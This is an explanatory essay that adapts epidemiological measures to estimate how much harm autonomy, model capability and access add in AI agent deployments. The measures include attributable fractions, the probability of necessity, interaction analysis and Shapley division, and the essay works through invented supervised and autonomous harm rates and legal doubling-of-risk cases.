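The sample size depends heavily on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 30 damaged mailboxes per 1,000 at the guidelines' threshold of 0.005, a standard formula gives about 410 mailboxes in each arm. Detecting a difference between 20 and 24 per 1,000 takes about 36,000 in each arm. Both figures assume independent mailboxes. If a handful of reviewers each handle hundreds, the trial needs more mailboxes, because one careless reviewer would affect many results at once. According to the guidelines, testing an interaction, such as whether autonomy does more damage in large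 mailboxes than in small ones, takes about four times the sample. For a company that only wants to know what autonomy adds, the sensible choice is to drop the person-alone and chatbot arms and spend the whole budget on the two versions of the agent.

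## Calculating the share of harm attributable to autonomy

Once a trial has measured the harm done by the supervised and autonomous versions of an agent, an assessor can calculate the share of harm due to autonomy. Epidemiologists have made the same kind of calculation for smoking, radiation and drugs since the 1950s, and have documented how it goes wrong.

Suppose a company runs a weaker and a stronger model in the same harness, with the same tools and credentials. For each task, it randomly chooses which model to use and whether a person must approve the agent's actions. It then counts the tasks in which a harmful event occurs, such as the loss of a customer's record. The figures are invented.

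| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger model | 20 | 120 |

### Risk difference, risk ratio and attributable fraction

For the stronger model, autonomy adds 120 − 20 = 100 harmful events per 10,000 tasks. This risk difference is the marginal risk of autonomy against a supervised baseline. The risk ratio is 120 ÷ 20 = 6, so the agent causes harm six times as often when it works alone.

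The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of harm in the autonomous tasks that would not have occurred if a person had supervised them. Of the 120 harmful events, 20 would still have occurred with supervision, so the fraction is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. Epidemiologists usually write it as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. The risk ratio here is 6, and 1 − 1/6 is also 83%. For the weaker model, the risk ratio is 4 and the fraction is 75%.

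The attributable fraction doesn't show how much harm there is. An agent that causes 1 harmful event per 10,000 tasks under supervision and 6 when working alone also has an attributable fraction of 83%, though its autonomy adds only 5 events. The fraction can also rise when the autonomous agent hasn't changed. If the company trained its reviewers better and halved the supervised rate from 20 to 10, the fraction would rise to 92%. Readers need both rates to tell whether a high fraction reflects a dangerous agent or good reviewers.

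The other 17% is the harm that would remain under supervision, which is not the same as the share attributable to capability. One harm can depend on several factors at once, so their attributable fractions can overlap and add up to more than 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar misreading about breast cancer, where people have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that the other 75% of the disease is unexplained.

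### The share of harm in a whole deployment

Most companies run some tasks autonomously and supervise others. Suppose 40% of the stronger model's tasks are autonomous. Out of 10,000 tasks, the 4,000 autonomous ones produce 48 harmful events and the 6,000 supervised ones produce 12, for a total of 60. If a person supervised every task, there would be 20. Autonomy therefore accounts for 40 of the 60, or 67%.

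The share of harm attributable to autonomy is a population attributable fraction. The epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula for it in a 1953 paper on lung cancer. The formula is p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)], where p is the share of tasks that are autonomous and RR is the risk of harm in autonomous tasks divided by the risk in other tasks. Here p is 0.4 and RR is 6, so the fraction is 0.4 × 5 ÷ (1 + 0.4 × 5) = 67%.

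The result depends on both how much autonomy the company grants and how dangerous that autonomy is. With the same agent, the fraction would be 33% if a tenth of the tasks were autonomous and 82% if nine-tenths were. For this reason, *Disease proportions attributable to environment* calls the population figure useless by itself for research into causes, and recommends splitting it into the prevalence of the exposure and the fraction among the exposed.

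*Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) illustrates the difference between a cause's share of all deaths and its share of deaths among people exposed to it. The example is leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada landed. High exposure to fallout accounted for 24.5% of all the deaths, but 37.6% of deaths among children with high exposure. A family suing over the tests would need the second figure, because both sides would already agree that their child's exposure was high.

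Levin's formula works for the invented company because the company assigned tasks at random. If operators had chosen which tasks to run autonomously, they might have picked the easy ones, and the comparison would mix the effect of autonomy with the effect of easier work. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Levin's formula can still give a biased answer even when the risk ratio has been corrected for confounding. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. A formula from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids it by taking the fraction of harmful events in autonomous tasks that is attributable to autonomy, corrected for confounding, and multiplying it by the share of all harmful events that came from autonomous tasks. In the example, autonomous tasks produced 48 of the 60 events, or 80%, and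 83% of those were attributable to autonomy, so the result is again 67%.

Attributable fractions also transfer poorly between populations when exposure is defined broadly. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes how a researcher applied Swedish results to the United States. The attributable fraction was 25% with two categories of exposure and 15% with three. "Autonomous" is also a broad category that could cover both an agent that checks in every ten minutes and one that runs all weekend, so a fraction from a company with mostly short jobs would mislead a company with mostly long ones.

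### More tasks and more harm per task

Suppose the company removes the approval step from the stronger model, and the number of tasks rises from 10,000 to 50,000 a month because the agent no longer has to wait. Harmful events rise from 20 a month to 600, which is 120 for every 10,000 tasks.

Of the 580 extra events, 80 would have happened even at the old rate of 20 per 10,000 tasks, because there are 40,000 more tasks. The other 500 come from the higher rate, which adds 100 events per 10,000 tasks across all 50,000.

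| | Tasks | Rate per 10,000 | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with approval | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| More tasks, same rate | 50,000 | 20 | 100 |
| After, without approval | 50,000 | 120 | 600 |

Changing the rate first gives a different split. At the old volume, the higher rate adds 100 events, and the extra tasks then add 480. The two splits differ by 400 events, which occur only with both the extra tasks and the higher rate.

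The 80 and 500 are the right figures if the company would still do 50,000 tasks with approval restored, for example by hiring enough reviewers. They also agree with the attributable fraction, since 500 ÷ 600 is 83%. But if the company can't hire more reviewers, restoring approval would cut the work back to 10,000 tasks and prevent all 580 events, or 97% of the harm. It would also leave 40,000 tasks undone. If employees did those by hand, the company should subtract the harm their mistakes caused from the harm it prevented.

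So the share of harm attributable to autonomy depends on what would replace it, and an assessor should say which replacement the figure assumes. Neither 83% nor 97% shows what the company could achieve in practice. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* similarly warns that the proportion of disease attributable to a cause does not account for the technical, social and economic obstacles to removing that cause.

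### Weighting harm by severity

So far every harmful event has counted the same, whether the agent deleted a newsletter or a signed contract. Suppose a minor event costs $100, a serious one costs $10,000, and 2 of the 20 events under supervision are serious. The autonomous agent causes 120 events in both cases below, but the number of serious ones differs.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Minor | Serious | Cost | Autonomy's share of the cost |
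|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 18 | 2 | $21,800 | |
| Autonomous, if reviewers mostly stop serious mistakes | 100 | 20 | $210,000 | 90% |
| Autonomous, if reviewers mostly stop minor mistakes | 117 | 3 | $41,700 | 48% |

In the last case, reviewers stop 99 of the 117 minor mistakes but only 1 of the 3 serious ones. That could happen if the serious ones tend to be in long code changes that reviewers skim. Autonomy would still account for 83% of the events, but less than half of the cost.

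Weighting also makes the estimate less stable, because a few serious events account for most of the total. If one more of the 20 supervised events had happened to be serious, autonomy's share of the cost would have been 24% instead of 48%. People can also disagree about the weights, especially for harms without a market price, such as a leak of private messages. An assessor who reports a weighted share should therefore also give the number of events at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

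### Harm that autonomy brings forward

An agent working alone might lose a customer's mail in the first week of a month, while a supervised agent would have lost it in the fourth. A company that counts losses at the end of the month will count one loss either way, so the attributable fraction for autonomy will be zero.

In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished excess cases from etiologic cases, a distinction that covers this situation. As Gatto and Campbell (2010) explain in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, an excess case is a person who would not have developed the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is a person for whom the exposure was a cause, meaning that without it the disease would not have occurred when it did. Every excess case is also etiologic, but an etiologic case is not excess if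 something else would have caused the disease later in the study.

Gatto and Campbell describe disease as the result of a "sufficient cause", a set of conditions that together are enough to produce it. One person can have more than one sufficient cause of the same disease. Similarly, an unsupervised deletion and a missing backup are enough to destroy a mailbox, and so are a disk failure and a missing backup. If the agent deletes the mail on day 3 and the disk fails on day 20, autonomy caused the loss, but the disk failure would have destroyed the mail by the end of the month anyway.

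Such overlaps are more common when the sets share a condition. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, an exposed person needs one further condition to fall ill from the exposure, and two unrelated conditions to fall ill without it. If each of the three conditions is present in 40% of people, 6.4% have all three. If the two sets share a condition, only two conditions are needed and the overlap rises to 16%. The missing backup is a shared condition, and many ways of losing data depend on it.

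Suppose each of the company's tasks is to look after one mailbox for a month, and that autonomy never prevents a loss. Of the 120 losses with the autonomous agent, 100 are excess cases, and the other 20 would have happened by the end of the month even under supervision. If autonomy made 12 of those 20 happen earlier, it helped cause 112 of the 120 losses, or 93%. But the monthly totals would be 20 with supervision and 120 without it whether autonomy sped up none, 12 or all of those 20 losses, so the true share could be anywhere from 83% to 100%.

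*Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that standard methods generally underestimate, by an unknown amount, the share of disease that an exposure helped cause. Its example is a workplace allergen that may give some employees asthma earlier than they would otherwise have developed it.

Recording the date of each harm helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, as *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* demonstrates with two people and their unexposed twins. The same argument applies to mailboxes, using invented dates. Two mailboxes each have an autonomous agent, and an identical copy of each mailbox has a supervised agent. In the first pair, the autonomous agent loses the mail on day 10 and the supervised agent loses it on day 20. In the second pair, nothing goes wrong in 30 days.

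Each agent's monthly total is one loss, so the attributable fraction is zero. Using the dates instead gives one loss in 40 days of operation with the autonomous agent and one in 50 days with the supervised agent. The ratio of these rates is 1.25, which raises the attributable fraction to 20%. But autonomy hastened the only loss that the autonomous agent caused, so it played a causal part in 100% of that agent's losses.

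Whether to count harm that autonomy only hastened depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many losses it would prevent by supervising the agent for a month should count excess cases. But a customer who lost her mail on day 10 and needed it on day 12 would have had it in time with a supervised agent, even if that agent would have lost it on day 20. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the injury would have happened later or not at all without it.

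### The probability of necessity

After a loss, the customer cares more about what happened to her own mailbox than about the average. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that occurred would not have occurred without a given factor. When the factor is autonomy, this is P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), where X = 1 means the agent ran autonomously, Y = 1 means harm occurred, and Y₀ is the outcome the same task would have had under supervision.

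Nobody can observe Y₀ for a task that ran autonomously, so even a perfect trial usually gives only a range. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the narrowest range that the harm rates allow. If p₁ is the probability of harm with autonomy and p₀ the probability under supervision, then without confounding:

- The lower bound is (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or zero if p₀ is larger than p₁.
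- The upper bound is the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀, divided by p₁.

For the stronger model, p₁ is 0.012 and p₀ is 0.002. The lower bound is (0.012 − 0.002) ÷ 0.012, or 83%. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.012 and 0.998, divided by 0.012, which is 100%.

The share is a range because it depends on how many tasks would end in harm with or without supervision. Among 10,000 tasks, 120 would end in harm if the agent worked alone and 20 would if a person supervised it. If all 20 are among the 120, then 100 of the 120 harms depended on autonomy, or 83%. But the 20 might all be different tasks, where supervision itself causes the harm, perhaps because the agent misses a deadline while waiting for approval. Then all 120 harms depended on autonomy, or 100%. If supervision caused the harm in 8 of the 20, the figure would be 108 out of 120, or 90%.

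The probability is exactly 83% if autonomy never prevents a harm that would have happened under supervision. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and it is often reasonable in medicine. For instance, *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2022) assumes that drinking at least 18 ounces of alcohol a week never prevents breast cancer. The assumption is riskier for agents, because waiting for approval can cause harm. An agent that must wait until morning for approval to install a security patch leaves the system open to attack all night.

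The range of 83% to 100% also assumes that the autonomous and supervised tasks are comparable, which random assignment ensures, and that the measured rates are accurate. If the company measured each rate on 10,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from about 3.7 to 9.6, so the lower bound of 83% could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 90%. The customer's case also has to be typical of the tasks in the trial. If her mailbox was ten times the usual size, the range may not apply to her.

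More detailed data can narrow the range. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. A treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. If 100 people in each group are treated, the treatment reduces the total number of bad outcomes from 90 to 50. But at least 30 of the 40 bad outcomes in the first group would not have occurred without it, so the probability of necessity is at least 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Likewise, an autonomous agent could be safer overall than a supervised one, even if most of the harm it caused would not have occurred under supervision.

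Knowing how the harm comes about can also tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives such bounds for analysts who know only part of the causal structure.

Confounding can change the answer completely. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug that relieves symptoms. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who get the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. The attributable fraction is only 12.5%, and the manufacturer argues that the drug makes little difference. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't.

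Together, the two sets of figures show that the drug killed both of the users who died, although it looks even safer in the second set than in the first. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The drug looks safer in the second set because terminally ill patients avoided it.

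Operators could create the same pattern by letting an agent run alone only on tasks so easy that a supervised agent would never fail at them. Any harm on those tasks would depend on autonomy, even if a trial on a mixture of tasks found a small attributable fraction. An assessor would need both the trial and the deployment records to notice this.

### The courts' doubling-of-risk rule

American courts have used this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. Since 1 − 1/RR is above 50% when the risk ratio (RR) is above 2, many courts ask whether the product more than doubled the risk.

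*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of such cases published by Schachtman Law, includes a 1982 decision that applied the rule to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in people who had received the swine flu vaccine. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied it to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. A customer of the stronger model, which has a risk ratio of 6, would easily satisfy the rule if a court applied it.

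The rule is sound for risk ratios above 2, as long as there is no confounding and the claimant is typical of the people in the study. The probability of necessity is then above 50%, possibly well above, which is why Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. The rule works less well for ratios below 2. In Glymour's figures from Utah, the risk ratio is about 1.6. If the families of all 30 highly exposed children who died had sued with only these figures, all would have lost, although on the same figures about 11 of the children would not have died without the high exposure. The 37.6% is also a lower bound. If fallout brought forward some of the other deaths too, the probability that it caused a given child to die when they did could be above 50%.

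In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) says that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the attributable fraction as the probability of causation without qualification, and complains that this error has entered precedents and legislation. Schachtman Law defends equating the two. It accepts that Greenland's objections could be true in principle, but replies that the claimant has the burden of proof. It adds that if there is serious evidence that the risk is concentrated in a subgroup, researchers can study that subgroup and use its risk ratio instead.

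This is a fair answer for a court, which has to decide who pays and must rule against a claimant who can't prove her case. It doesn't help a risk assessor, because a failure to prove causation doesn't show that there was none. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, says that a risk ratio below 2 doesn't by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not. The judge in the Agent Orange litigation of 1984 also separated the two roles, noting that a government agency may ban a toxic substance even when the probability of harm is very low.

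Other critics object to applying group figures to individuals at all. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, places this beyond the limits of epidemiology, although it acknowledges that many courts have done it. If 120 customers sued over the stronger model with no evidence except the two rates, all 120 would win, including as many as 20 who would have lost their data anyway.

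British judges have been more sceptical. In the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her employer had increased her total exposure by 18%, and argued that her daughter had to prove it had more than doubled the exposure. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/1.18, or about 15%. The employer still lost, because a special rule for mesothelioma in British law requires only a material increase in risk. The court also said that epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for finding causation. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, point out that the discussion of doubling was obiter, meaning the decision didn't depend on it and lower courts needn't follow it.

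Lord Phillips, one of the judges, remarked that most injury claims arise from accidents, where the cause is seldom in dispute because an expert can describe exactly what happened. Statistics matter more for diseases whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Damage by an AI agent is usually closer to an accident, since a log may record which command deleted the mail and when. But an investigator can't tell from an autonomous agent's log whether a reviewer would have approved the command, and might instead look at how the company's reviewers behaved on other tasks. If the reviewer on duty that week approved every request within a second, supervision would probably not have saved the customer's mail, even though the risk ratio for the agent as a whole is 6.

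## Dividing harm that autonomy and capability cause together

When the invented company's stronger model works unsupervised, autonomy accounts for 100 of its 120 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, or 83%. If the company kept the agent unsupervised but went back to the weaker model, the rate would be 40, so capability accounts for 80 of the 120, or 67%. The two shares add up to 150%.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

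The arithmetic is correct, and a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976 explains the result. Each condition in a sufficient cause, such as the missing backup in the mailbox example, is a component cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with a light switch. A light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb, but people see the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. People can make the same mistake about agent incidents. If a company removes its approval step on Monday and loses a customer's record on Tuesday, people will probably blame autonomy, although the loss may have depended just as much on the model and its permissions.

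Suppose the stronger model finds a database clean-up command that the weaker model would have missed. The command wipes a customer's record, and nobody is there to reject it. The record would have survived if the model had been weaker or if a person had been checking, so the event counts among both the 100 events attributed to autonomy and the 80 attributed to capability.

Rothman and Greenland give a similar example about head and neck cancer, using hypothetical rates. Among people who both smoke and drink, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol, because many cases would not occur without both. The sum of such percentages has no upper limit, since each case can have any number of component causes. Rothman and Greenland use this point to answer critics of a 1970s estimate that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. The critics had argued that smoking, diet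 and alcohol caused too much cancer for the estimate to be right, which would follow only if every case had a single cause. A software vendor would make the same mistake by arguing that because 67% of the harm is attributable to capability, at most 33% can be attributable to autonomy.

The factor that seems responsible also depends on what varies in the data. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait, yellow shanks, that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain gets it, while a farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn will blame the diet. In the same way, a company that runs several models, all unsupervised, will find that harm varies with the model, while one that runs a single model with and without approval will find that harm varies with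 autonomy, though both could be describing the same kind of incident.

### Separating the interaction

To avoid double counting, the company can start with the weaker model under supervision, which causes 10 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, and work out how many each change adds.

| Part of the 120 events | Calculation | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Weaker model, supervised | 10 |
| Capability alone | 20 − 10 | 10 |
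| Autonomy alone | 40 − 10 | 30 |
| Interaction | 120 − 10 − 10 − 30 | 70 |

The interaction is the 70 events in the joint effect that neither factor produces alone. Autonomy's 100 events are the 30 it causes alone plus these 70, and capability's 80 are the 10 it causes alone plus the same 70. If the company measured each rate on 10,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 43 to 97.

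"Capability alone" means the effect of upgrading from one model to the other. The 10 background events also depended on capability, since a model that could do nothing would cause no harm. In Rothman's terms, every sufficient cause includes some capability as a component, so capability's attributable fraction would be 100% against a baseline of no capability.

Researchers who have only risk ratios can calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI). The risk is 2 times the background rate with the stronger model alone, 4 times with autonomy alone and 12 times with both. RERI is 12 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 7, so the interaction adds seven times the background risk. That is 7/12, or 58%, of the joint risk but 64% of the 110 events above background, so researchers should state which total they use.

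Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives figures for lung cancer. The risk is 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects would predict, but only 78% of what multiplying the risk ratios would predict. Two factors that both have an effect always interact on at least one of these scales, so saying that autonomy and capability interact, without naming the scale, conveys very little.

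VanderWeele and Knol recommend the additive scale for deciding where to spend limited resources. Suppose the stronger model working alone caused 70 events rather than 120, and the company had enough reviewers for only 10,000 tasks. The reviewers would prevent 50 events if assigned to the stronger model and 30 if assigned to the weaker one. Comparing ratios might lead the company to choose the weaker model, because autonomy would multiply its harm by 4 and the stronger model's by 3.5.

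### What the interaction shows about how harm happens

The 70 is a net figure, so it is not necessarily the number of tasks that went wrong because they combined a strong model with a lack of supervision. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) imagines a group of two people, one who will fall ill after either of two exposures and one who will fall ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill and the two together make both people ill, so the effects add up and the interaction is zero, even though one person needed both exposures to fall ill.

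The same pattern could be present in the company's tasks. Assume that neither the upgrade nor autonomy ever prevents a harmful event. Some tasks might go wrong with either change alone, and each of these cancels out one task that needed both. There are at most 10 such tasks, because the upgrade alone adds only 10 events. Therefore, between 70 and 80 tasks needed both changes.

That assumption may be false, since a stronger model could avoid some of the weaker model's mistakes. VanderWeele and Knol explain that a RERI above 2 shows that some cases need both factors, even if each factor sometimes prevents harm. The company's RERI is 7. The other three combinations produce 10, 20 and 40 events, 70 in total. Even if these events were all on different tasks, and all 70 tasks were among the 120 that go wrong with both changes, the other 50 would go wrong only with both.

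None of this shows that autonomy changes the model's behavior. Suppose the stronger model attempts 120 destructive commands and the weaker one 40, whether or not anyone is watching, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the commands from either model. The supervised rates would then be 30 and 10, and the interaction would still be 120 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 60. Most of the company's interaction could therefore arise just because reviewers catch more destructive commands when the model attempts more.

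### The order of subtraction

Some assessors will want the shares of autonomy and capability to add up to the 110 events above background, with no separate entry for the interaction. One way to do this is to remove the factors one at a time. Restoring approval first cuts the rate from 120 to 20, and then going back to the weaker model cuts it to 10. Reversing the order gives a very different division.

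| Order of removal | Autonomy | Capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore approval, then change the model | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Change the model, then restore approval | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Average of the two orders | 65 | 45 | 110 |

The assessor attributes the whole interaction to whichever factor they remove first. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a factor's sequential attributable fraction as a share of all cases, so autonomy's fraction is 83% when it is removed first and 25% when it is removed second. The paper shows that the factors' fractions add up to the same total in every order.

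A sequential figure is useful when changes are planned in a particular order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests it for health measures that will be introduced one after another. If the company is restoring approval this month and might replace the model next year, the first row of the table gives the expected effect of each step. The upgrade adds only 10 events in that row because reviewers are already catching most of the mistakes, so the figure doesn't show that capability is nearly harmless.

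The last row shows the Shapley division, a method from cooperative game theory for splitting a group's winnings among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. With two factors, it assigns each one its own effect plus half of the interaction, so autonomy's share is 30 + 35 = 65 and capability's is 10 + 35 = 45.

The number of orders grows quickly with the number of factors. Ferguson and colleagues divided the risk of stroke among ten factors, which can be removed in about 3.6 million orders, so they averaged each factor's share over a random sample of 10,000 orders. The ten factors together accounted for 88.6% of strokes, and high blood pressure had the largest average share, at 23.0%.

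### What the Shapley axioms justify

The case for the Shapley division rests on four conditions, which *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists along with the result that no other division satisfies all of them:

- **Completeness:** The shares add up to the whole joint effect, here 110 events.
- **Dummy:** A factor that makes no difference in any combination gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** Two factors that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
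- **Linearity:** If the harm is the sum of two kinds, such as lost records and leaked messages, each factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two kinds.

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes that a single principle can replace the last three: every pair of players should share equally in what they gain by cooperating. This rule makes sense for business partners, who can each refuse to cooperate, but it is harder to see why it should apply to a language model and a missing approval step.

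Splitting the interaction equally makes more sense when different people are responsible for each factor. Suppose one team chose the stronger model, another removed the approval step, and the company wants to charge the damage to their budgets. An equal split is reasonable because neither team could have caused the interaction alone. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* proposes a method of this kind for what it calls risk accounting. But the team that chose the model could object that it had been promised the approval step would stay. The axioms don't settle that dispute because they don't account for what each team knew.

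The Shapley figure also doesn't measure how much harm removing autonomy would prevent. Restoring approval would prevent 100 events per 10,000 tasks with the stronger model and 30 with the weaker one. It would prevent 65, the Shapley figure, only if the company gave half its tasks to each model. If the rate for the stronger model working alone were 50 instead of 120, there would be no interaction, and autonomy's Shapley share would be 30, exactly what approval would prevent with either model. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* makes a similar point about the Global Burden of Disease study, which assigns each loss of health to one cause. Removing a cause would reduce the losses by exactly the amount assigned to it only if the causes were independent.

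The Shapley share understates what approval would achieve in the company's case, but Shapley shares can also overstate the effect of removing a factor. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models eleven barriers to challenging an algorithm's decision. The barriers block people one after another, so removing any one achieves almost nothing. Yet their Shapley shares are fairly even, with the largest at 11%. The paper sensibly treats the shares as an allocation under its model, not as a causal claim.

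A division whose parts add up to the total is easy to misread. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* criticises using such divisions to guide health policy, but accepts them for rankings if users say openly that the weights reflect value judgments. Its example is County Health Rankings, which gives 40% of the weight to social and economic factors and 20% to clinical care. The creators of the rankings acknowledge that no set of weights is correct. A company could reasonably use Shapley shares to compare the overall risk of its products, but it should use the 100 events when deciding whether to hire reviewers.

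### Adding access as a third factor

Suppose all four rates came from agents that could edit the company's whole customer database. The company repeats the trial with agents that can edit only the records assigned to each task, which gives eight combinations.

| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, assigned records | 4 | 8 |
| Stronger model, assigned records | 6 | 14 |
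| Weaker model, whole database | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger model, whole database | 20 | 120 |

Of the 120 events in the last cell, supervision would prevent 100 (83%), the weaker model 80 (67%), and narrower access 106 (88%). These attributable fractions add up to 238%. If the company had already narrowed access, it would gain little by adding supervision, because approval prevents only 8 events per 10,000 tasks when the stronger model can edit only its assigned records.

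Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, show how to separate the interactions among three factors. They measure each pair's interaction with the third factor absent, and whatever remains is the three-way interaction. In the company's case, the baseline is now 4, so there are 116 events to divide:

- Autonomy alone adds 4, capability alone adds 2 and access alone adds 6.
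- Autonomy and access together add a further 26, capability and access 8, and autonomy and capability 4.
- The other 66 appear only when all three are present.

The Shapley division splits each pair's interaction in half and the three-way interaction into thirds. Autonomy gets 4 + 13 + 2 + 22 = 41, capability gets 30 and access gets 45.

Autonomy's share has fallen from 65 events to 41, although the agent is the same and approval would still prevent 100 events. The earlier division assumed access to the whole database, so autonomy and capability split harm that also depended on access. Counting tools and credentials as separate factors could reduce autonomy's share again. A vendor that wanted autonomy to look unimportant could list more factors, so readers of a Shapley share should check which factors the analyst included.

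Three-way interactions are also hard to measure. Katsoulis and colleagues studied how smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet interact in their effect on mortality among 15,903 Greek women, 1,204 of whom died during the study. They estimated a three-way RERI of 1.98, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 3.96. The estimates for each pair of factors without the third were slightly negative, and none was statistically significant. A company with only a few dozen incidents has little chance of filling in eight cells reliably.

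### When the stronger model is safer on its own

So far, the stronger model has caused more harm than the weaker one, with or without supervision. Suppose instead that the stronger model causes only 30 harmful events per 10,000 tasks when it works alone on the whole database, and the other three rates stay the same.

| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks | Supervised | Autonomous | Effect of autonomy |
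|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Stronger model | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Effect of the upgrade | +10 | −10 | |

This could happen if the stronger model makes fewer mistakes but reviewers find them harder to spot. For example, reviewers might stop 30 of the weaker model's 40 mistakes but only 10 of the stronger model's 30.

The interaction is now 30 − 20 − 40 + 10 = −20. The Shapley division gives autonomy 20 events and capability zero. Autonomy's figure is twice its true effect for the stronger model and two-thirds of its true effect for the weaker one. Capability's zero is worse, because readers could conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter, when the upgrade prevents 10 events if the company runs its agents unsupervised and causes 10 if it supervises them. An assessor should report autonomy's effect separately for each model here rather than an average.

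Epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction, because the effect of one factor changes direction depending on the other. Changing the scale can't remove it, because the upgrade raises the risk in one column and lowers it in the other whether the company subtracts the rates or divides them. Katsoulis and colleagues warn that RERI gives wrong answers for protective factors and advise recoding them, for example by treating the failure to take a helpful drug as the exposure. That doesn't help here, because going back to the weaker model is also harmful in one column and protective in the other.

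VanderWeele and Knol describe a simple test for a crossover. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each group and checks whether one lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below it. With 10,000 tasks in each cell, the interval for the upgrade's effect would be about 1 to 19 under supervision and about −24 to 4 without it. Because the second interval includes zero, the company couldn't yet be confident that the stronger model was safer when unsupervised.

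### When capability leads people to grant autonomy

The trial sets autonomy and capability independently, but in practice people tend to give more capable systems more autonomy. ExxonMobil's scheme, for instance, caps a system's autonomy according to its capability level. Greater capability can therefore cause harm indirectly, by leading operators to stop checking the system's work.

In a hypothetical example with the original rates of 10, 40, 20 and 120, the company lets the weaker model work alone on 20% of tasks, then raises this to 60% after upgrading to the stronger model. For simplicity, the company picks the autonomous tasks at random, although real operators choose them deliberately, which creates confounding in field data. The weaker model's overall rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 events per 10,000 tasks, and the stronger model's is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 120 = 80.

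The total effect of the upgrade is 80 − 16 = 64 events. If the company had upgraded but left 20% of tasks autonomous, the rate would have been 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40, an increase of 24. The other 40 events come from the extra autonomy. In *causal mediation analysis*, the increase of 24 is called the natural direct effect because it doesn't pass through the intermediate factor, autonomy. The increase of 40, which does, is called the natural indirect effect.

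The indirect effect also has two parts. The upgrade leads the company to stop supervising a further 40% of tasks. That would have added 0.4 × 30 = 12 events even with the weaker model. The other 28 occur because autonomy is more dangerous with the stronger model.

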